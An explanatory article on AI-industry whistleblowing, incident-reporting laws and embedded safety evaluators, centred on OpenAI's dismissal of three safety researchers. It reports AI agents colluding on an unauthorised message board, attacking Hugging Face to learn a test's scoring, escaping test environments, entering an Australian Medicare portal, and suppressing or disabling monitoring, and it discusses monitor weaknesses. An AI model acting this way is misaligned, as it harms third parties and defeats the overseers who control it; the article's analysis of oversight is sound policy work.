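Six cases are too few to show that speaking out usually works. Even if AIWI had picked them at random, six successes out of six would be consistent with a true success rate of about 61%, because at that rate all six would succeed about one time in 20. AIWI instead relied on public sources, so it could not include an engineer who kept quiet after her manager suppressed her report. Journalists are also more likely to follow a story in which the company backs down. We don't know how many of the 48 or more cases that AIWI reviewed but left out ended with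 no change.

The finding about internal channels has a similar weakness. It covers only people who eventually gave their names, and people who go straight to a reporter have more reason to stay anonymous.

AIWI did not contact the companies, and it supports whistleblowers, so it has some reason to emphasise their successes. It says Frances Haugen's testimony about Facebook "directly shaped" the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. She probably influenced both, but both were already in draft when she went public in autumn 2021. AIWI is more careful about Kokotajlo, and says nobody knows how directly his case influenced SB 53 or the federal whistleblower bill.

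Sources can have an effect while remaining anonymous. In August 2025, insiders leaked a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Afterwards, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. The document was convincing because readers could judge it without knowing who had leaked it.

But anonymity can fail. In another of AIWI's cases, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories containing leaks with internal records and find out which employees had seen the information.

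### Gebru, Jones and Aschenbrenner

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's ethical AI team, co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and energy use. According to AIWI, her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it, and Google then pushed her out. Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google AI, told staff that she had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. He also said she had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. Gebru replied that she had offered to discuss a leaving date and that Google had fired her immediately.

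About 7,000 people signed a letter supporting Gebru, members of Congress sent Google questions, and the company reorganised its work on responsible AI. But two months after Gebru left, Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with her, and accused Mitchell of copying confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Gebru's paper revealed no secret about a Google product, so it was closer to ordinary criticism than to whistleblowing.

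Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found in late 2023 that Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which had built the underlying model. He posted an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and says Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter. In 2024 he wrote to senators, the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. Microsoft said it had strong internal channels for such reports and had encouraged him to use them. OpenAI said the technique he had reported did not get past its safety systems.

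Reporters didn't have to take Jones's word for what he found, because anyone with an account could type in his prompts and see the pictures. This gave him a great advantage over most people who test AI models, such as an engineer with the log of an unreleased model that reporters can't try themselves.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team at OpenAI and thought the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. He says he wrote a memo about this in 2023, sent it to some of the directors after a security incident, and received a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 and, he says, told him the memo was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

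OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. He had shared a document with three outside researchers and described it as harmless brainstorming, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal. If his account is right, being able to take concerns directly to the board did not protect him.

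Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, finds Aschenbrenner's account credible. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and Mowshowitz points out that this made the company look worse once Aschenbrenner repeated it in public. Mowshowitz suspects this experience influenced how OpenAI handled its next dispute with safety researchers, when it gave much less detail.

### OpenAI's leak inquiry

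Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Before they joined, they helped write a paper on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers can read this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful, and OpenAI relied on it when investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The three feared that AI companies would switch to models that reason for longer but write down fewer steps.

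Most of what the public knows about their dismissal comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

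Korbak knew Greenblatt through the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had let METR conduct a limited inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He complained inside the company that METR might not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt talked on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

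On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak, and its security team questioned several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

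About a week later OpenAI called each of the three to a separate meeting at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October. The news was public by that evening, when Common Dreams published *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026). The three say they didn't tell the press.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing, according to KJZZ. Balesni says he heard a similar complaint about talking too much to outside safety groups. Both say OpenAI's leaders also cited their disappearing messages.

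Wang says that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it almost a year earlier. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain in their October open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the executive's emails appeared in Wang's inbox mixed with her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by mistake in September and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI later said that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong.

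They addressed the letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to let outside evaluators in as promised, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to keep supporting open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also wanted clear rules for these discussions, because they had lost their jobs in October over conduct that seemed normal in September.

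Korbak and colleagues denied being The Information's source. They argued that the article had damaged their effort to persuade several companies to agree on limits. This makes it less likely that they leaked the story, though people sometimes leak things that end up hurting their own cause. The group had also heard rumours that it had shared a memo meant for the board, but said OpenAI had never asked them about it.

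OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as describing a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI has not published details.

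An OpenAI research leader also told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it.

| Subject | Agreed | Disputed | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | Korbak used it to talk to Greenblatt, and OpenAI had not approved the app | Whether disappearing messages were misconduct or sensible security | What the deleted messages contained |
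| The leak about Astra | OpenAI questioned the three during its inquiry | Whether they gave Greenblatt confidential information; he denies leaking any to The Information | Who told The Information |
| Work with METR | Korbak's job included talking to METR | Whether he broke a clear rule | Which conversations OpenAI objected to |
| The executive's email | Wang still had access to the inbox | Whether she did anything wrong | What OpenAI objected to, if not the access |
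| Motive | All three had publicly criticised the direction of AI development | Whether OpenAI dismissed them for safety advocacy | What evidence the decision-makers had |

### Was it retaliation?

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thought the reasons were probably pretexts, partly because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI held all three meetings at the same time. This is some evidence of a pretext, but a single leak inquiry could also uncover a different breach by each person. OpenAI reportedly cited Wang's access to the inbox and then said the access wasn't the problem, which is more suspicious.

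The disappearing messages are hard to interpret. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and many people use them routinely. But an investigator who suspects a leak will wonder what the messages said, and the researchers can no longer show them to clear their names.

OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish evidence about former employees, but it could still tell each of the three, in writing, which rule they broke and when. If the rule was as clear as OpenAI says, OpenAI should have a written version from before the chats. The researchers say OpenAI was making up its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along.

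Balesni has suggested a third explanation, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". OpenAI's managers could have sincerely but wrongly believed that the three were leakers. That would be less sinister than retaliation, but it could frighten the remaining staff just as much. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns.

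If OpenAI's suspicions were right, a better written policy wouldn't have protected the researchers. Anthropic, which announced in October that it would give METR's staff access to its systems, tells employees to share information with them. But it makes an exception for model architectures, the internal designs that OpenAI thought the three researchers had revealed.

### Did the three make a protected disclosure?

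If California law applies to all three, the conduct OpenAI alleges was probably not a protected disclosure, because the state's whistleblower laws don't cover reports to outside safety groups. Grassley's federal bill wouldn't help either.

By the researchers' own accounts, their contacts with outsiders were not really whistleblowing. Korbak says he was doing his job when he talked to investigators OpenAI had invited, and Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt. Neither claims to have revealed a danger that OpenAI was hiding.

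The three have a better argument based on what they said inside OpenAI. They say that they raised concerns about the new designs, and Balesni took his to a director. As safety researchers, they probably count as covered employees under SB 53, but their warnings would also have to meet its test for catastrophic risk. A warning that the industry might one day build unreadable models is probably too general. They would have a much stronger case if they warned that a model already in training was hard to monitor and could carry out cyberattacks on its own. Korbak may have given a warning like this, since he had been studying why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor.

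The researchers would then have to link their internal warnings to the dismissals. The timing would help, because Balesni was promoting his proposal in August and lost his job on 1 October. If they succeeded, OpenAI would have to prove that it had other grounds, and a court would want to know whether other employees used Signal for work and kept their jobs. OpenAI says that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, so it would also have to prove the other reasons.

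Wang has the hardest case under these laws, because opening an email discloses nothing. She had also signed a public letter in July asking the US government to slow AI development, but according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed it, so her signature alone does not explain why the company singled her out. It is unclear whether any of the three has brought a legal claim.

### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

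On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's decision to "fire apparent whistleblowers". According to Constantin, they asked what the three people fired had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

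The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly by early December. Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) gives 10 August as the date of an earlier letter from him and dozens of other members, which OpenAI took three weeks to answer. Members of the minority party can't normally force a company to reply, but from January Democrats will control House committees, which can issue subpoenas.

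The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut off METR, but it didn't. On 16 November OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would send embedded evaluators into the company. But it limited their contact with staff. If Apollo's evaluators are approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must tell the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

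Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so, as thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Staff now have a clearer idea of what is allowed, which is part of what Korbak and colleagues asked for. But an engineer who distrusts her managers can't confide in these evaluators, because they would have to tell the company about her before she could explain what was wrong.

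In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress leads to an irreversible loss of control. The case could also help people who know more than they can say in public, because a confidentiality agreement normally doesn't allow a former employee to refuse to testify if the state's lawyers summon her.

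### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon revealed no company secrets when he resigned from Anthropic in September, so people argued about his warning rather than his conduct. Resigning still cost him equity, which had not vested when he left, according to NDTV.

Coxon's resignation attracted lawmakers' attention, and in the following days Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed pacing AI development. His resignation wasn't the only reason, because more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed the July letter and the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many people. Coxon seems to have testified later, since CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) includes a video about testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower".

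Coxon's warning also depended on what other people had disclosed. He said METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him, and he resigned days after reading it. METR could write it only because OpenAI had opened some of its records and Korbak, who was still working at OpenAI, had helped METR investigate them.

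## What do regulators and the public learn without a whistleblower?

The METR report that shook Jacob Coxon was not leaked, and OpenAI itself announced its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Companies must also send some information to governments, and they publish more by choice. If regulators and the public received every serious warning in these ways, engineers would rarely need to risk their jobs to provide one.

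### Which incidents must a company report?

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
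2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour don't count.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

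Only the fourth kind of incident can be reported to the state before anyone has suffered harm, and the exception for tests excludes many of these incidents. Suppose an engineer runs 40 trials to see whether a model will switch off its monitoring, and it does so in 6. The company has no incident to report, because she designed the trials to bring out that behaviour. If the model did the same thing six times while writing ordinary code for the company, executives would have to decide whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If they decided it didn't, nobody outside the company would see the case.

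The exception is sensible because safety teams try hard to make models misbehave, and a company that had to report every time they succeeded might run fewer tests.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much the definition can miss. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and the damage was almost certainly far below the $1 billion that counts as a catastrophe. The best argument for a compulsory report is that the agents got around OpenAI's controls during a test of hacking skill that wasn't designed to bring out deception. OpenAI could reply that escaping from a test environment is not deceiving the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI made this public on 21 July. Had the law applied, it would have had until 4 August to tell the state.

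When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he described the attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither CBS nor the Associated Press mentions a claim that OpenAI missed an SB 53 deadline. OpenAI had disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That fits the fourth kind of incident better than the attack does, but OpenAI could still argue that this ability didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely.

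New York and Illinois use nearly the same list of incidents as California but allow only 72 hours to report them. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can start as soon as a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its decision about whether one has. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and SB 53 doesn't define discovery.

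The EU's AI Act has a wider definition. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These include serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these developers sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for some other harms. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025.

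| Law | Dates of effect | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour report | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
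| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same list | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | A yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same list as California's | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | A yearly anonymised summary from 2029, and redacted audits |
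| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; AI Office enforcement from 2 August 2026 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication |

Some legal guides still describe an older version of the New York law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts New York's threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people. The final version uses 50, like California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley law firm, 2026).

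### Who gets to read the reports?

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist can't get one through a records request. Each state will instead produce a yearly report that combines incidents and removes the companies' names. Illinois has until 1 January 2029 to produce its first. If a developer there reports an incident in January 2027, the public could wait almost two years to learn that something happened.

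Officials can share more among themselves. California's attorney general and emergency office may send individual reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after seriously considering trade secrets and security. New York's office has similar discretion. According to Wiley's alert, it can also write rules requiring companies to publish information after an incident. Such rules could eventually make New York's system more open than California's.

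States also receive regular information about models that companies use internally. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York has a similar requirement, but the state must agree to any other schedule. These summaries could be the only official warning a state gets about a model that the company never releases. But they too are exempt from public records laws, and because the company writes them, officials who read that monitoring "worked as intended" have no test logs to check that claim against.

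The fines are small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, since only developers with revenue above $500 million count as large. New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. California's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

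### Can an auditor catch what the company left out?

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid notes and copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the redacted version to the state.

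The audit may not cover incident reports, however. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and published reports, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations generally, which is broader than the text. The auditor should at least examine how the company identifies incidents, because the company's framework has to describe this, but a company could have a good procedure and still fail to report an embarrassing case.

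### What do companies publish about their models?

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Many companies already publish long safety reports, often called system cards, and these can satisfy the law. A developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

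The duty begins when a company makes the model available for outsiders to use. A company that only uses a model internally doesn't have to publish a report on it, even if the model writes much of the company's code. The law also doesn't require companies to publish every test result. The public can learn from a summary which dangers the company looked for, but a reader who sees "no significant evasion of monitoring" can't tell whether the model never evaded monitoring or did so in 6 of 40 trials.

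Companies sometimes disclose problems that the law probably doesn't require them to report. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models exceeded a test's intended limits. Outside testers also publish their own reviews, but often with the company's permission. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed both facts at the top of the post, so readers could at least take them into account.

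### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR. They had two days in OpenAI's offices at first and returned twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could read agents' logs, including the models' written reasoning.

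METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring system worked rather than to steal the answers.

Three people couldn't read all of this carefully in six days, since each would have had to get through about 490 messages and files an hour, eight hours a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, and warned in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

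That weakness makes the conclusion about the agents' purpose less certain than the figures. Software can count messages fairly reliably, but deciding why hundreds of agents attacked a company takes judgement. Mother Jones considers the inquiry incomplete. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators' own account of their methods supports the criticism.

They were free to publish that criticism of their own work, along with their findings. The terms were stricter for a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which METR and Redwood carried out between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers and kept their work devices on its premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

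The two researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary 72 days after the review ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but CNA reports that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

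### Who has become an embedded evaluator?

Short inquiries begin after something has gone wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators continuing access to its work, and Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". Both companies then tried to keep significant control over what the evaluators could publish, partly for fear of losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

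Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closer to the original promise. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, though it can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these publicly without revealing what was removed.

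Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom to publish than METR, which is at the highest of the company's three planned levels of access. Those at the lowest level need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission, but the company can redact their reports.

OpenAI admitted its first four evaluators in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their terms with those for evaluators at Anthropic.

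| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with access similar to employees'; no veto over findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The section on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Lowest level of access; needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, owned by Accenture | Anthropic | Tests of models' abilities, safeguards and behaviour | Early stage, with less access and freedom to publish than METR |
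| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Chooses its own priorities within that run; a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only internally |
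| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; publishes some findings |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.)

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its findings. It also won the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. This improves on the earlier monitoring review because readers will be able to see where information is missing.

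The evaluators at OpenAI still have much less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages might include an engineer's complaint that a launch is moving too fast, and they would show who knew about a problem and when. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Balesni said outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there.

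None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. This is the most serious gap for a regulator, because breaking a published framework is one of the few safety failures that SB 53 makes illegal. METR could report such a failure at Anthropic, but its first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

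Some evaluators also have commercial ties to the companies. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Neither case shows that an evaluator softened a finding, but a firm that hopes to sell other services to a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other major business with the companies they assess.

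### What does the White House accord add?

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

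The accord has already had some effect, or at least given companies a reason to cite. OpenAI said its November assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi thinks this may be true, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention the stronger promise of employee-like access that Altman made 17 days before the signing.

A board committee should help warnings reach directors, who can then question executives or delay a release, but it doesn't give regulators or the public a report. An auditor could, but Tom's Guide notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine and publish. Under the accord, the government couldn't penalize a company for withholding a critical audit.

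### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SB 53 had been in force for almost six months, so the intrusion is a useful test of what the law would have revealed.

Any deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered the intrusion. If its staff noticed it the day it happened, the 15 days would have ended on 3 July. If they first found it in old logs on 1 August, they would have had until 16 August, 59 days after the agent entered the portal. A company with weak monitoring can therefore report an intrusion later and still meet the deadline.

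OpenAI probably didn't have to report the intrusion. Entering a government portal doesn't by itself kill or injure anyone, and the state would have had to show that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Even a compulsory report would have gone to California's emergency office. SB 53 has no general duty to tell the victim, so Australia's government would have depended on OpenAI to warn it or on California to pass the report along.

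The public waited at least 33 days to learn of the intrusion at the Australian site. ITPro places OpenAI's admission about it among those that followed the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI announced on 21 July. ITPro doesn't say when OpenAI discovered the intrusion or when it warned Australia's government. The gap between the discovery and the warning is more useful for judging OpenAI's honesty than the total delay. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion late, its monitoring was poor, but if it knew in June and waited, it chose to leave the Australian government uninformed.

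### What can an insider still add?

An insider can show that a report is false. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. If a safety report says that a model never interfered with its monitoring, an evaluator who finds a contrary log months later can prove the statement wrong, but the law may still excuse it. An engineer can help prove that the company didn't act in good faith by producing an email in which the head of safety discussed the log before the report was published.

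Insiders are also often the best source on when a company learned of a problem. A company might report that it discovered a problem on 10 March, although one engineer had described it in a message to another on 12 February. Under California's 15-day rule, the report would have been due by 27 February. OpenAI's embedded evaluators can't search Slack for such a message, and a state official wouldn't know to ask for it.

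A missing report is even harder for outsiders to detect, because they see no report whether nothing happened or the company failed to disclose an incident. An employee can tell the state which incident to look for and who investigated it, and can also reveal warnings that no law required the company to report. The two OpenAI employees' emails about weak monitoring reached the public through *The New York Times*, not through an incident report or an audit.

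In California, the handling of an insider's report depends on which office receives it. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from members of the public. The attorney general can sue, and SB 53's ban on retaliation covers safety staff who report to that office. Their reports are also exempt from public records requests. But from January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised report about them, which should give Californians their first official account of what AI companies' safety staff have been telling the state.

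## When should a risk be disclosed to a regulator, and when to the public?

California's attorney general can keep a safety researcher's report confidential. If the researcher tells a newspaper instead, anyone can read about the danger, and she can't take the information back. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) says that public disclosure raises more ethical questions than reporting inside the organisation or to a supervisory authority.

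The law largely determines the consequences a whistleblower could face for going to a regulator or to the public. Whether she should do either is a separate question, because a disclosure can be right even if it is illegal, and the law permits some that are reckless.

### The case for confidentiality

A full report on whether a model can help with cyberattacks might include the questions that got the most useful answers, which a criminal could then use. Even if the report has many readers, it takes only one to do harm. A foreign rival could also copy a technique and use it with fewer safeguards. These are good reasons to withhold methods, but they seldom apply to conclusions, such as how often a model switched off its monitoring. Secrecy can also leave victims unprepared. Hugging Face might have guarded against OpenAI's agents if it had known that OpenAI's models were getting out of their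 test environments.

Companies also need secrecy to earn back the billions they spend on training, and the law protects their trade secrets for that reason. But drug companies have to report side effects to regulators and can still keep their manufacturing methods secret, so AI companies could presumably report dangers without revealing how they train their models. However, regulators require drug trials, whereas AI companies choose many of their own tests and can drop one that embarrasses them. People who care about safety should therefore worry that a company may run fewer tests or write less down if any bad result could end up in the press. This is a reason to show a bad result to a regulator before showing it to a reporter.

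Advisers learn more when a company trusts them to keep its information confidential. DeepMind could not tell its health reviewers about some of Alphabet's plans because they had not signed a confidentiality agreement. If an adviser leaks one document, the company could also deny access to every later adviser. But never speaking out may also do harm, because the public could take an adviser's presence on an ethics board as a sign that she approves of the company's actions. Her access is worth protecting only while she can use what she learns to change something.

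Early findings are often wrong, even when the test is fairly good. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. It will flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so an alarm will be right only 32% of the time. A researcher who called a newspaper after each alarm would be wrong about two times in three, and people would soon stop listening. But a 32% chance that a model is dangerous is too high to ignore, so she should take the result to someone who can have the test repeated, perhaps a regulator, rather than to a newspaper.

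### The case for transparency

If nobody outside the company hears about a danger, the company alone decides how serious it is. The executives who judge a test result may own shares that rise in value when the model launches, which can bias even honest people toward treating the danger as minor. Companies can reply that they know their models best and would suffer badly from a disaster, but their shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $2 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $2 trillion, and other people would bear the rest.

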